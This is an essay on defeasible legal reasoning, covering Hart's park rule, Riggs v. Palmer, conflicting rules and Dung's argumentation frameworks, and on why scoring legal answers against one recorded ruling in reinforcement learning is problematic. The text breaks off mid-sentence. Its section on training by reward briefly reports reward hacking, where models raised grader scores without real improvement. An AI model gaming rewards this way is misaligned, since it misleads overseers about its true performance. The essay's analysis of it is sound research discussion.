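# Defeasible legal reasoning and the limits of scoring legal arguments by a single correct answer

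## What are defeasible arguments and outcome scores?

Legal reasoning uses sources of law and a set of facts to reach a conclusion about what someone must, may or must not do. Most of its conclusions are defeasible, which means that good reasons support them on present information, but a further fact, an exception or a stronger rule can overturn them. Developers of AI systems often test and train their models by comparing a model's final answer with a single answer recorded beforehand. This method has worked very well in mathematics and programming, but applying it to legal questions raises difficulties, partly because of the nature of legal argument and partly because of how the scoring works.

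### Proofs and defeasible arguments

A deductive proof guarantees its conclusion if its premises are true. If all dogs are mammals and Fido is a dog, then Fido is a mammal, and no later information can undermine that conclusion unless it shows that a premise is false. Logicians call deductive inference monotonic because adding premises can add conclusions but never remove any.

Much everyday reasoning has no such guarantee. Someone who hears that Tweety is a bird concludes that Tweety flies, but withdraws the conclusion on hearing that Tweety is a penguin, although Tweety is still a bird and birds still usually fly. This is non-monotonic inference, in which adding a premise can remove a conclusion that followed before. The legal theorist Giovanni Sartor writes such rules as P1 ∧ … ∧ Pn ⇒ Q, or "if P1 and … and Pn, then presumably Q". Anyone who accepts the rule and its conditions should accept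 Q as long as no prevailing argument points the other way.

In *Defeasible Reasoning*, the philosopher John Pollock distinguishes deductive from defeasible arguments by whether a person can rationally give up the conclusion while keeping all the premises. This is impossible with a deductive argument but common with a defeasible one. For example, someone who has seen only white swans may infer that all swans are white. If they then see a black swan in Australia, they abandon the generalisation but still believe that the swans they saw earlier were white.

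The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart brought the word "defeasible" into philosophy from law in the late 1940s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning*, he pointed to conditions that defeat the claim that a contract exists even where the facts satisfy the standard definition of a contract. He was also thinking of judges, who must rule on an incomplete set of facts, those the two parties choose to present. Researchers in artificial intelligence arrived at the same form of inference in the early 1980s, mostly without knowing the philosophical work, and named it non-monotonic logic.

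A defeater is a reason that overturns a defeasible argument, and Pollock distinguishes two kinds. A rebutting defeater supports the opposite conclusion. If Herbert, an ornithologist, reports that not all swans are white, his report rebuts the generalisation from observed white swans to the conclusion that all swans are white. An undercutting defeater breaks the link between premises and conclusion. Suppose that Simon, who is reliable, says that Herbert is incompetent. Simon's remark takes away the reason for relying on Herbert's report. Herbert still made the report, and the remark is no evidence that all swans are white, because Herbert may have been right by luck.

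The distinction matters because the two conflicts end differently. A rebuttal leaves two arguments with contradictory conclusions, and the conflict stays open unless a priority ranks one above the other. Sartor explains that an undercutting argument needs no priority, because the argument it attacks contains nothing that counts against the attacker. One can also simply dispute a premise, which works against both deductive and defeasible arguments.

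### The ambulance in the park

A by-law bans vehicles from a public park. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, calls this the most famous hypothetical in the common law world. It comes from a 1958 debate between Hart and the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller. Hart used it to distinguish a rule's clear applications from doubtful ones, where the open texture of general words leaves it unclear whether the rule applies. His clear case was an ordinary car. In a later variant, an ambulance arrives at the gate.

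Suppose the ambulance drives in. It is a vehicle and the by-law bans vehicles, so the driver is presumably liable to a fine. We then learn that the driver was answering a call for a visitor who had collapsed by the pond. An exception for emergencies now supports the opposite conclusion. This argument is a rebutting defeater, and it prevails because the exception has priority over the general ban. Telephone records later prove that nobody was ill and that the driver was taking a short cut home. The emergency argument has lost a premise and nothing else defeats the original argument, so the driver is liable again. Logicians call the original argument's recovery reinstatement. A lawyer who answered "liable", then "not liable", then "liable" would have been right each time on the information available, although the by-law never changed.

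Sartor finds the same pattern in three simplified rules from the Italian civil code. A person who culpably damages another's property is liable; a person who lacks mental capacity is not; and the excuse of incapacity does not cover those who brought the incapacity on themselves. If John smashes Tom's car while he lacks mental capacity from taking illegal drugs, the drug-taking undercuts his excuse without disputing his incapacity. The park example would work the same way if the emergency exception did not protect a driver who had caused the accident. A reader can work out the result of three arguments unaided, but for larger sets of arguments that attack one another, logicians use formal models called argumentation frameworks.

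Some by-laws state their exceptions. Rother District Council, in England, forbids anyone to land an aircraft in its parks and open spaces except in an emergency or with the council's consent. Hart's rule against vehicles in the park has no such clause, and lawyers who agree that an ambulance may enter disagree about why. The legal scholar Richard Fallon suggests that a reasonable hearer would not take the words to cover an ambulance on an urgent call. *No ambulances in the park?*, a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, quotes Fallon and replies that a gatekeeper who let the ambulance in, and said that evening that no vehicles had been in the park, would be lying. On this view, the words do cover the ambulance, but a separate social norm about emergencies defeats the instruction. This view has the advantage of explaining why the same excuse works against very different instructions,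 such as an order to go and buy soup meat.

Knowing what counts as a vehicle does not settle the case. *How Should AI Interpret Rules?* (2021) describes a hypothetical homeowners' association that enforces the park rule with an AI system that is very good at recognising vehicles. The system bans a quiet electric motorcycle, although the residents had adopted the rule because of noise. Then an ambulance arrives for an injured person. Recognising a vehicle accurately establishes one premise of the argument for excluding it, but gives no information about the argument's defeaters.

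### Who gives a legal answer, and for what purpose

Law students commonly learn to set out an answer in four parts: issue, rule, application and conclusion. In the ambulance case, the issue is whether the driver broke the by-law. The rule is the ban and any exception to it. The application matches the evidence to the rule, which involves deciding, for instance, whether a fainting fit that passed in a minute was an emergency. The conclusion, "liable" or "not liable", is the shortest part and the only one that a person could get right by guessing between two options.

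What makes such an answer good depends on who gives it. The council's advocate makes the strongest honest case for liability and the driver's advocate makes the strongest honest case against it, so both can do excellent work and reach opposite conclusions. An adviser estimates what a court would do and says what might change that estimate, so "probably not liable, provided the call log holds up" is useful advice. A judge has to decide. Sartor notes that when the arguments about the law are evenly matched, the judge must give one of them priority, whereas an argument that rests on an unresolved question of fact fails for lack of proof. An examinee works with invented facts and tries to show command of the material, which can include arguing well for a view that the answer ultimately rejects.

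A court's ruling is therefore the product of one of these roles, the judge's. Someone who grades a model's answer against that ruling may be comparing an adviser's or advocate's answer with a judge's decision.

### Training by reward

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each token from possibilities with different probabilities. In reinforcement learning, developers have the model answer a question, score the answer with a number called a reward, and adjust the model to make text with a high reward more probable. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic check determines the reward. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) describes RLVR as a core driver of progress in models that reason at length before answering.

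*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek on its reasoning model, gives examples of such checks. For a mathematics problem, the model must put its final answer in a set place, such as a box, and a program compares it with the known result. For a programming problem, the developers run the code against prepared test cases. They also rewarded the model for following the required format, but they put no constraint on the reasoning itself. The score of R1-Zero, the version they trained by reinforcement learning alone, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition.

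These are outcome rewards, which depend only on whether the final answer passes. A process reward scores the reasoning steps that lead to the answer, and developers usually obtain one by training a second model to grade those steps. Process rewards are attractive because, as Agrawal and colleagues observe, an outcome reward cannot distinguish a useful step from a spurious one, so training can reinforce shortcuts that happen to reach the right answer.

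The grader makes mistakes, and the model learns to exploit them during training. DeepSeek's developers avoided learned graders for reasoning tasks because they had seen reward hacking, in which the training score rises without any improvement in what it is meant to measure. Agrawal and colleagues saw the same problem when they trained directly on combined step scores, which rose while the rate of verified correct answers stayed flat. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also warns that step scores may favour fluent reasoning that ends in a wrong answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as a surprising result of R1 that outcome rewards were enough. But all this evidence comes from fields with a dependable final check, so it gives little guidance for fields without one.

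The reward still has to become an instruction to change the model. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek's researchers proposed in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), does this by comparison. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a separate network to estimate how well the model should be expected to do. GRPO instead samples a group of G answers to the same question and uses their average reward as the standard. The advantage of answer i is

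$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{d}$$

where r_i is the reward of that answer, m is the mean reward of the group and d is the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely its rewards spread. Answers above the group's average become more probable and answers below it less so. Two further terms in the training objective limit the size of each change and hold the model near a reference version of itself. Group sizes vary: DeepSeekMath sampled 64 answers to each question, DeepSeek-R1 sampled 16, and *Residual Advantage* (2026) reports a setting with 8.

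When rewards are 1 or 0 and a share s of the answers in a group are correct, the mean reward is s and the standard deviation is √(s(1−s)). A correct answer then has an advantage of √((1−s)/s), and an incorrect one has −√(s/(1−s)). The advantage of a correct answer is therefore larger when correct answers are rarer in the group. If all the answers are right, or all are wrong, every difference from the mean is zero and the model learns nothing from the rewards. (Programmers add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) For a model that answers correctly with probability p, Agrawal and colleagues give the chance of this as p^G + (1−p)^G. It is not rare on hard questions. Before training, one of their models earned no reward on 41.7 per cent of the problems in a standard mathematics collection and on 79.2 per cent in a harder one.

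Under outcome supervision, every token in an answer receives the same advantage. DeepSeekMath's process supervision scores individual steps, normalises those scores across the group of answers, and gives each token the sum of the normalised scores for the steps that end at or after it. Neither calculation is specific to mathematics. If a developer replaces the known mathematical result with a court's ruling, outcome training will make everything in an answer that matches the ruling more probable, including its bad arguments. It will also make good arguments less probable when they appear in an answer that doesn't match, along with the rest of that answer.

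### Three claims about uncertainty

Calling law uncertain can mean that new information can defeat a conclusion, that a question has several defensible answers, or that nobody can check an answer easily. A defensible answer is a conclusion that a competent lawyer could reach from the sources by sound argument, whether or not a court would adopt it. None of these three claims entails either of the others, so uncertainty in general is too vague a reason to conclude that scoring legal arguments by a single correct answer must fail.

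Suppose a pilot lands a helicopter for fun in one of Rother's parks, and the file contains no consent from the council. The pilot has broken the by-law. Competent lawyers would agree on this conclusion, and a clerk could confirm it in minutes. It is still defeasible, because a letter of consent found later would overturn it.

A scooter raises a different problem. In an example from COHUBICOL, a research project on law and computation, a visitor reads the park rule as a ban on vehicles that endanger passers-by and rides a scooter in. A police officer reads the rule more broadly and issues a fine. They can agree on every fact about the scooter and still disagree about what the rule bans. Rival legal conclusions like these are normally defeasible too, because a later ruling could defeat either one, so the clearest proof that the claims are independent comes from arithmetic. "Name a prime number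 between 20 and 30" has two acceptable answers, 23 and 29. Each has a deductive proof, and checking either takes seconds.

A question can also be hard to check without being defeasible or lacking a single correct answer. A long mathematical proof in ordinary prose is either valid or not, and no later discovery can defeat a valid one, yet a referee may need months to check it. In the park example, there may be a single true answer to whether the visitor by the pond was in real danger when the ambulance passed the gate, but it would take a doctor and several witnesses to establish it.

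These difficulties need different remedies. If the only worry is that new information could defeat the answer, a tester can fix the facts and the date of the law, and one recorded answer may then work well. This does not help with the scooter, because two answers are defensible and the one that isn't recorded will be scored as a mistake. If checking is expensive, more money or better tools may solve the problem. We therefore need to know what scoring against one recorded answer measures and encourages when any of these difficulties may be present, and whether it would be better to grade by stated criteria, compare answers with one another or check parts of the argument formally.

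## Why can legal conclusions be defeated?

Even when the facts and the date of the law are fixed, some legal questions have one answer and others have several, depending on what could defeat the conclusion. A missing letter of consent and a principle that nobody has yet weighed against the rule are different kinds of threat to a conclusion. Legal philosophers have argued about these threats since Hart gave them a common name, and some doubt that they should be grouped together. The Italian legal theorist Pierluigi Chiassoni counts eleven kinds of things that his colleagues call defeasible, including facts, beliefs, contracts and claims.

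### Hart's borrowed word

In property law, an interest in land is defeasible if some later event can end it. If a donor gives a school a field for as long as the school uses it for sport, the school owns the field, perhaps for ever, but loses it by building houses there. In "The Ascription of Responsibility and Rights" (1949), Hart borrowed the word to describe a feature of legal concepts such as contract and trespass, because he could find no ordinary English word for it. He explained, in a passage quoted by Atienza (2023) in *Defeasibility and Balancing*, that lawyers usually cannot define such a concept by necessary and sufficient conditions, because any set of conditions may be adequate in some cases but not in others. They have to add a list of exceptions after the word "unless".

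Hart later declined to reprint the paper. Atienza attributes this to its other thesis, ascriptivism, which holds that a sentence such as "he did it" assigns responsibility more than it describes an event. Critics convinced Hart that he had stretched this idea too far. Loui (1995), in *Hart's Critics on Defeasible Concepts and Ascriptivism*, finds that even the critics thought defeasibility the most agreeable part of the paper. Hart kept the substance of defeasibility, insisting in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that a rule ending in "unless…" is still a rule. Meanwhile, the English philosopher Stephen Toulmin had built defeasibility into a general model of argument. In his example, a man born in Bermuda is presumably a British subject, unless both his parents were aliens or he has become a naturalised American.

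### Exceptions inside and outside the text

Some exceptions are written into the statute. New York's nineteenth-century law of wills forbade anyone to revoke or alter a written will "except in the cases hereinafter mentioned", which it then listed. Someone named in a valid will was presumably entitled to the property, but proof that the testator had revoked the will in one of the listed ways defeated the claim. Defences such as duress work in the same way. Lawyers who know the list and the facts will normally agree on the result.

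New York's statutes on wills made no exception for an heir who murdered the person who made the will. In 1880 a farmer, Francis Palmer, made a will leaving most of his estate to his grandson Elmer. Two years later Elmer, aged sixteen, poisoned Palmer for fear that he would change the will. Palmer's two daughters sued to keep the property from Elmer. They lost in the lower courts, but in 1889 the state's highest court ruled for them by five votes to two in *Riggs v. Palmer*. Judge Earl admitted that the statutes, read literally, gave the property to the murderer, and offered two arguments against reading them literally.

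Earl argued that judges should imagine asking the legislators whether they meant the statute to cover the case. The legislators wanted property to go where testators wished, he reasoned, and no reasonable legislator would have wanted to benefit someone who killed the testator to get it. He compared the statute to a law of Bologna that punished anyone who drew blood in the streets but did not apply to a barber who opened a vein there. His other argument was that general maxims of the common law control all statutes and contracts, including the maxim that no one may profit from his own wrong. The American philosopher Ronald Dworkin later emphasized this second argument.

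Bayón (2002), in *Why Is Legal Reasoning Defeasible?*, distinguishes two ways an unstated exception to a rule can arise. Rule-makers decide in advance how to weigh the reasons usually present in a class of cases. Sometimes a case falls under the rule's wording even though the reasons for the rule do not support applying it there. At other times those reasons apply, but so does a competing reason that the rule-makers never weighed. Either way, a judge considering an exception must also take into account the reasons for having rules at all.

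Judge Gray, dissenting, thought those reasons decisive. He said he would gladly follow his conscience if the law left the matter to it, but the legislature had listed the ways of revoking a will and had thereby excluded all others. He cited a Kentucky case of 1820 in which a beneficiary had snatched the will away to stop the testator from destroying it. The court upheld the will because the statute required an act of revocation, not just an intention to revoke. Gray also objected that taking away Elmer's inheritance would add to the punishment the criminal law had already imposed.

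Most lawyers now find Earl's conclusion obvious, but according to Meyer (2024), in *The Great Murdering-Heir Case*, most American state courts rejected the decision for its first thirty years, as did the leading legal scholars. Meyer suspects that the judges in the majority could not bear to see Elmer enjoy the farm after serving only about four years in a reformatory, and that they picked their principles to justify that result. This is a hypothesis about motives, but the other courts' rejection of the decision is on record, and it is good evidence that competent lawyers could defend either answer.

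In *Price v. Hitaffer* (1933), a man had shot his wife and then himself, and his administrator claimed half of her estate. The judges of the Court of Appeals of Maryland described the two lines of American decisions on such claims as "the two views which this court is at liberty to take", and chose New York's.

The murder exception now has exceptions of its own. *The Slayer Rule Revisited* (2012), a note by the New York law firm Farrell Fritz, mentions accidental killing, self-defence and disabilities that rule out a guilty state of mind. Courts also took time to work out how far the exception reaches. 125 years after *Riggs*, a court extended it to a man who was responsible for killing his mother-in-law and stood to receive her property through the estate of his wife, who had died after her mother. The New York Appellate Digest reported the case in *Husband, Criminally Responsible for the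 Death of His Mother-in-Law, Could Not Inherit* (2014).

### Rules that conflict

Two valid rules can require opposite results in the same case. Lawyers rank them by three old maxims. A higher rule prevails over a lower one (*lex superior*), so a constitution defeats an ordinary statute. A later rule prevails over an earlier one of the same rank (*lex posterior*), and a more specific rule prevails over a more general one (*lex specialis*). These maxims are enough to settle many conflicts.

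The Maryland case looked like one of these. The state's constitution provided that no criminal conviction should cause anyone to forfeit an estate. A statute gave the surviving husband of a childless woman half her property if a parent, sibling, nephew or niece also survived her. The only rule against him was a common-law maxim, and legislation normally outranks the common law. The judges denied that the maxim conflicted with either the constitution or the statute. They reasoned that the husband had never acquired his wife's property, so he had nothing to forfeit, and that the legislature had never meant its statute to displace so basic a maxim. The ranking of rules matters only after someone has decided that the rules conflict, and whether they conflict can be the point in dispute.

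The maxims can also conflict, as when a general rule is later than a specific one. Sometimes neither rule is more specific. *Automating Defeasible Reasoning in Law* (Lim, Mahajan and colleagues, 2022) uses an invented regulation under which cars may drive at 90 km/h on workdays and at 130 km/h on highways. Both limits apply on a highway on a workday, so the drafter has to add which one applies "despite" the other. Sartor holds that priorities between legal norms are indeterminate, and the Dutch logician Henry Prakken regards the rules for ranking them as defeasible too. Bayón replies that in some standard conflicts nobody could seriously doubt which norm prevails. His point seems right for a statute that plainly contradicts a constitution, but weaker for cases like *Price*.

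### Doubtful words

Lawyers sometimes cannot agree whether a rule covers a case. Hart (1958) argued in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, in a passage reproduced in Harvard's *Legal Theory*, that a general word has a core of settled meaning, without which people could not communicate, and a penumbra of debatable cases. For "vehicle", the core includes the car, and the penumbra includes bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes. Deduction cannot settle a case in the penumbra, because the dispute is about whether the rule's condition holds. Hart thought that judges must decide such cases in light of some aim, though not necessarily a moral one.

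Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, replied that nobody interprets a rule one word at a time. Suppose some local patriots want to put a working Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. A truck is as clearly a vehicle as a car is, but few people would feel sure that the rule against vehicles forbids the memorial. Fuller also imagines a law against sleeping in railway stations. At three in the morning, a passenger has nodded off upright while waiting for a late train, and another man has settled down on a bench with a blanket and pillow but is still awake. The law's wording covers only the passenger, but anyone who considers why a town would pass such a law would expect it to cover only the man with the pillow. If Fuller is right, we need to know a rule's purpose even to identify its clear cases.

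His examples are strong, but they may illustrate something else. Lawyers doubt whether a scooter is a "vehicle". The memorial truck is a vehicle, but they doubt whether the ban should apply to it, which makes it a candidate for an unstated exception of the kind in *Riggs*. Bayón separates open texture from defeasibility on the ground that vagueness affects a rule's ordinary conditions as much as its exceptions. The American legal philosopher Brian Bix also separates them, though he thinks that they leave judges with the same sort of choice. Open texture makes a conclusion defeasible in a modest way, because the conclusion depends on one reading of a word and a rival reading may prevail.

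### Balancing principles

The German legal philosopher Robert Alexy distinguishes two ways of applying norms. A rule makes a definite requirement, and judges apply it by subsumption, which means finding that the facts meet its conditions and drawing the consequence. A principle, such as freedom of expression, requires people to achieve something as far as the facts and the rest of the law allow. When two principles conflict, judges have to balance them. The result is a rule for cases of that kind, which judges can then apply by subsumption. Atienza notes that Alexy means this as a rational reconstruction of what the German Constitutional Court and other European courts already do.

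Alexy later put balancing into a formula. In simplified notation, the weight of principle 1 relative to principle 2 is

$$w = \frac{I_1 \times A_1 \times R_1}{I_2 \times A_2 \times R_2}$$

where I is the seriousness of the interference with each principle, A is the principle's weight in the abstract and R is the reliability of the factual assumptions behind each side. He grades interference as light, moderate or serious, with the values 1, 2 and 4. Principle 1 prevails if w is greater than 1, and principle 2 if it is less.

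In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), the US Supreme Court struck down a New York law that limited bakery workers to ten hours a day. The majority weighed freedom of contract against the state's power to protect health and safety. Atienza argues that Justice Holmes, who dissented, weighed the same two things and came to the opposite result. To illustrate the formula with this case, suppose the abstract weights and the reliability of the evidence are equal. A judge who thinks the interference with contracts is serious and the danger to health is moderate gets 4/2 = 2 and strikes the law down. A judge who reverses the two grades gets 2/4 = 0.5 and upholds it. Both have done the arithmetic correctly, but they disagree about the grades, and the formula gives them no way to settle that disagreement.

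Bayón argues that if lawyers share a convention about which principle prevails in such a case, weighing consists of making that convention explicit. If they share none, he thinks there is no legal basis for weighing and the judge simply decides.

### Who has to prove the exception

Even a lawyer who knows every exception seldom knows all the facts. Courts deal with this by dividing the burden of proof between the parties. Bayón imagines a rule that people are liable for damage they knowingly cause, unless they acted under duress or in self-defence. The claimant has to prove the damage and usually the knowledge, while the defendant has to prove duress. A court can therefore hold someone liable without proof that there was no duress. Rule 8(c) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, for instance, requires defendants to plead affirmative defences, including duress, fraud and the expiry of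 the time limit for suing.

The standard of proof matters too. *Annotated Defeasible Logic* (Governatori and Maher, 2017) gives an example in which A injures B and claims self-defence. A was much stronger than B, which suggests that the injury was unjustified, but the evidence does not settle whether B threatened A. In the paper's model, a credible argument against the justification is enough for civil liability, while criminal liability requires that argument to overcome the doubt about the threat. On the same evidence, A is therefore liable to pay compensation but not liable to punishment, although the civil and criminal questions each still have one answer.

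The Scottish legal philosopher Neil MacCormick made procedure an important part of his account in "Defeasibility in Law and Logic" (1995). Hart had started from concepts and their lists of exceptions, whereas MacCormick paid more attention to people making claims that others may answer. Bayón quotes his remark that defeasible reasoning has more to do with prudent attitudes towards propositions than with the propositions themselves. MacCormick could therefore accept that legal reasoning is defeasible while rejecting a special, defeasible kind of "if … then".

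Bayón adds that whether people are liable depends on what happened, but whether a court should declare them liable depends on what the parties proved. This distinction matters for anyone who uses rulings as recorded answers. If a woman acted in self-defence but has no witnesses, the judge may be right to rule against her, even though a lawyer who knew the whole story would be right to say that she isn't liable.

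### Can a legal system refuse to add exceptions?

Hart and many of his followers thought that legal rules are defeasible by nature. Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, had already distinguished whether law must be a matter of rules from whether it can be. Schauer (2011), in *On the Open Texture of Law*, rejects Hart's inference that legal rules must be defeasible because law is open-textured. His main argument, which Ferrer Beltrán and Ratti summarise in *Legal Defeasibility*, is that a rule that leads to an absurd or unacceptable result gives way only if some official has the power to adapt it on the spot, and legal systems can grant or withhold that power. Defeasibility therefore depends on how a legal system treats its rules, not on the nature of rules.

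There are good reasons to deny officials the power to add exceptions to a rule. People can plan around a rule that officials will not adjust, and officials who may add exceptions will sometimes add bad ones. For example, most countries don't let a well-informed seventeen-year-old vote, although the reasons for an age limit hardly apply to her, and few people want polling clerks to judge political maturity. Bayón expects every legal system to have some rules to which officials cannot add exceptions, and Gray wanted the law of wills to work this way.

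Sartor replies that defeasibility is essential because general legal concepts have to cover such varied situations that they can describe them only tentatively and need exceptions. The Spanish legal philosopher José Juan Moreso concedes that a wholly formalist system is possible, and that ancient Roman law may have been one, but argues that we would now consider such a system badly designed. These replies explain why a sensible legal system would let its judges add some exceptions, but they don't refute Schauer's argument because they don't show that every legal system must do so. How far a particular system does so is a question of fact, on which experts also disagree. Richard Tur finds the practice widespread in common-law courts, while Jonathan Nash concludes that American courts mostly treat legal norms as indefeasible.

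But Schauer's argument applies only to exceptions that judges add. A country that forbade judges to add exceptions would still have statutory exceptions, conflicting rules and parties who fail to prove facts. The polling clerk who turns away a voter she believes is seventeen will change her mind if a birth certificate shows that the voter is eighteen.

### Can lawyers write the exceptions into the rule?

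The Argentine logician and legal philosopher Carlos Alchourrón made a different objection, which was that defeasible reasoning needs no logic of its own. Let p stand for the conditions of a rule, e for an exception and c for the legal consequence. A defender of defeasible logic writes p ⇒ c and lets e defeat the inference. Alchourrón observed that people who say "if p then c" often mean only that p is sufficient given certain assumptions that they take for granted. We can state the assumption and write

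$$(p \land \lnot e) \rightarrow c$$

which is an ordinary deductive conditional. If e turns out to be true, then the premise "not e" was false. The argument was valid all along, and its conclusion falls because one of its premises has fallen. For exceptions that the legislator never considered, Alchourrón proposed a test: e is an implicit exception if the legislator would have included it on thinking of the case. Aristotle had described equity in the same way, as Atienza points out, and Earl asked much the same question about Elmer Palmer.

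Bayón extends the argument to burdens of proof. In his view, a judge who grants c when the claimant has proved only p is applying another rule, addressed to judges: if the claimant has proved p and the defendant has not proved e, grant c. Both conditions are known to hold at the end of the trial, so the conclusion follows by deduction, even though the inference may seem non-monotonic.

Lim and colleagues show that a computer can do some of this rewriting. Their method removes phrases such as "despite" and "subject to" by adding the negation of the stronger rule's conditions to the weaker rule. If the highway limit prevails, the workday limit becomes "if it is a car, and it is a workday, and it is not a car on a highway, then 90". Rules that yield to several others can end up with very long conditions, though many of these can be simplified. The method also needs a consistent ranking of the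 rules. In one version of the example, the workday rule yields to the highway rule, the highway rule yields to a rule for sports cars, and the sports-car rule yields to the workday rule. The program cannot rank these rules, so someone has to change the regulation.

Defenders of defeasible logic say that Alchourrón's approach begs the question by adding a premise, "not e", that the lawyer never stated. Bayón answers that they have yet to explain what is wrong with treating a default assumption as a premise. His argument seems stronger. Both sides agree that the lawyer must withdraw the conclusion, but they disagree about whether to describe this as a defeated inference or a false assumption.

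A more serious reply is that nobody has the full list of exceptions in advance. Sartor argues that a rule complete with all its exceptions is unattainable. Adding "unless there is some good reason to the contrary" would not solve this, because people would still have to find out which reasons are good. Jaap Hage, a Dutch legal theorist, adds that legal reasoning could not start from a complete rule, because a lawyer would get to that rule only by finishing the reasoning. In 1888 a New York lawyer could not have deduced the answer to Elmer's case from a rule with a murder exception, because the parties were disputing whether the law contained one.

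Bayón replies to Hage that lawyers find the right rule by guessing and revising, but a judge justifies a decision by stating the best available rule for cases of that kind, with the exceptions found so far, and deducing the result. This reasoning is deductive even if the rule turns out to be mistaken. Against Sartor, he argues that if the exceptions could not be specified and no convention ranked the competing principles, the law would be indeterminate wherever those principles applied. The only way to avoid this conclusion would be to say that judges can see the right answer in each case without any general standard, an ability he finds mysterious. Some philosophers have looked for a middle way. Holton, in *The Exception Proves the Rule*, develops a logic in which rules bind although nobody can list all their exceptions, but *Exceptions and Supersession* rejects his solution.

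Alchourrón's objection therefore holds for the justification of a decision once the judge has settled on a rule. It also holds before the decision in areas of law where the list of exceptions is closed, and a program that uses ordinary logic may be enough there. Where the list is open, rewriting the rule does not solve the lawyer's problem, because she still has to assume that no further exception applies, and she may be wrong.

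### Which conclusions have rivals?

We can tell a contested answer from a revisable one by asking whether lawyers could still disagree if they had the same evidence and the same sources of law on the same date, and none of them had made a mistake. If they could, the question has several defensible answers.

| What could defeat the conclusion | Answers once the evidence and the law are fixed |
|---|---|
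| A stated exception or defence | Usually one |
| An unstated exception | Often several, until a court or legislature settles the point |
| A conflicting rule | One if the maxims clearly rank the rules; several if the maxims disagree or lawyers dispute the conflict |
| Open texture | One in the core, several in the penumbra |
| A competing principle | Several, unless lawyers agree which principle prevails |
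| A burden of proof | Usually one for a given standard of proof; several if the evidence is open to different assessments |

A legal question that divides good judges can later come to have one answer without any change in its wording. In 1889, good judges in New York disagreed about whether a murderer could inherit under his victim's will. The same question has one answer in New York today, but that answer is still defeasible because evidence that the killing was an accident would overturn it.

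## How do formal models decide which argument prevails?

The ambulance case is easy to follow because it has only three arguments. In a longer dispute, whether an argument survives may depend on an attack several steps away. Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, gave logicians a way to calculate which arguments survive. He wanted a mathematical account of the old saying that whoever has the last word laughs best. In his example, two people whose countries are at war argue about who is blocking negotiations. Each blames the other's government for not recognising his own, so neither can win. Then one adds that the other's government is a terrorist government, which would justify not recognising it. If the exchange stops there, he has had the last word.

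### Arguments and attacks

Dung's argumentation frameworks consist of a set of arguments and a list of which arguments attack which. They contain no other information about the arguments, such as their premises or how convincing they are.

A set of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks itself or another member. A set defends an argument if each of that argument's attackers is attacked by at least one member of the set. A conflict-free set that defends all its members is admissible. Dung assumes that a rational person accepts only admissible sets, because she can then answer every attack on the arguments she accepts.

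The ambulance case has these arguments:

- L: The ambulance is a vehicle and it was in the park, so the driver is liable.
- E: There was an emergency, so the driver is not liable.
- N: The telephone records show that nobody was ill, so there was no emergency.

N attacks E, and E attacks L. These three arguments can form eight sets, five of which are conflict-free: the empty set, {L}, {E}, {N} and {L, N}. {L} is not admissible because nothing in it attacks E, and {E} is not admissible because nothing in it attacks N. The empty set, {N} and {L, N} are admissible.

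An extension is a set of arguments that someone can accept together, and Dung defines several kinds. The most cautious is the grounded extension. For a finite framework, we can find it by starting with the empty set and repeatedly collecting the arguments that the current set defends. If F(S) stands for all the arguments that S defends, then

$$F(\varnothing) = \{N\}, \qquad F(\{N\}) = \{L, N\}, \qquad F(\{L, N\}) = \{L, N\}$$

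N enters first because nothing attacks it. L enters second because N defends it by attacking E. The third step adds nothing, so the grounded extension is {L, N} and the driver is liable. Before the telephone records turned up, the framework contained only L and E, and the same calculation gave {E}, so the driver was not liable. Adding N removed E from the accepted arguments and reinstated L.

Computers can quickly decide which arguments prevail when no chain of attacks leads back to where it began. Bench-Capon describes a procedure for such cases in *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks*. It accepts every argument that has no attacker, deletes the arguments that these attack, and repeats. The number of steps grows only in proportion to the number of attacks.

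### When neither side can win

Suppose the police officer in the scooter example argues that the rider is liable, because a scooter is a vehicle. The rider argues that he isn't, because the rule covers only dangerous vehicles. Each argument attacks the other, and nothing ranks one above the other. The empty set therefore defends neither argument, so the grounded extension is empty.

Dung's preferred extensions are less cautious. A preferred extension is an admissible set that stops being admissible if we add anything to it. In the ambulance case, {L, N} is the only one. The scooter case has two, one containing the officer's argument and the other containing the rider's, because each argument defends itself by attacking the other. Dung's own example of this is Richard Nixon, who was presumably a pacifist because he was a Quaker and presumably not a pacifist because he was a Republican.

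Two preferred extensions with opposite conclusions are evidence that a question has two defensible answers only if a competent lawyer would accept the framework's list of arguments and attacks. A framework contains only the attacks that someone has entered, so a silly argument will fare as well as a good one if nobody has entered the obvious reply to it.

A rule for choosing extensions is called a semantics, and different semantics can give different answers even when nobody disputes the arguments. Suppose an ambulance driver says he never entered the park. One witness says the ambulance was beside the pond at noon, and another says it was beside the bandstand at the same moment. The witnesses' accounts attack each other, and both attack the driver's account, which attacks the argument that he is liable. The driver's account does not attack theirs because the court trusts either witness more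 than him. This gives two preferred extensions, one for each witness, and both contain the argument that the driver is liable. The grounded extension is empty because every argument has an attacker. Someone who accepts whatever appears in all the preferred extensions will hold the driver liable, and someone who relies on the grounded extension will not, though both have calculated correctly.

Preferred extensions can also be much harder to compute. Deciding whether an argument belongs to at least one of them is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large framework.

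### Inside the arguments

Dung's framework takes as given which arguments attack which. ASPIC+, which grew out of a European research project of 2004–2007, adds an account of where the arguments and attacks come from. In *The ASPIC+ framework for structured argumentation*, Modgil and Prakken build each argument as a tree, with premises at the bottom and a conclusion at the top. Strict rules (→) guarantee their conclusions, while defeasible rules (⇒) only create a presumption. Premises are either axioms, which no argument can attack, or ordinary premises, which are open to attack.

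Part of the park example could look like this:

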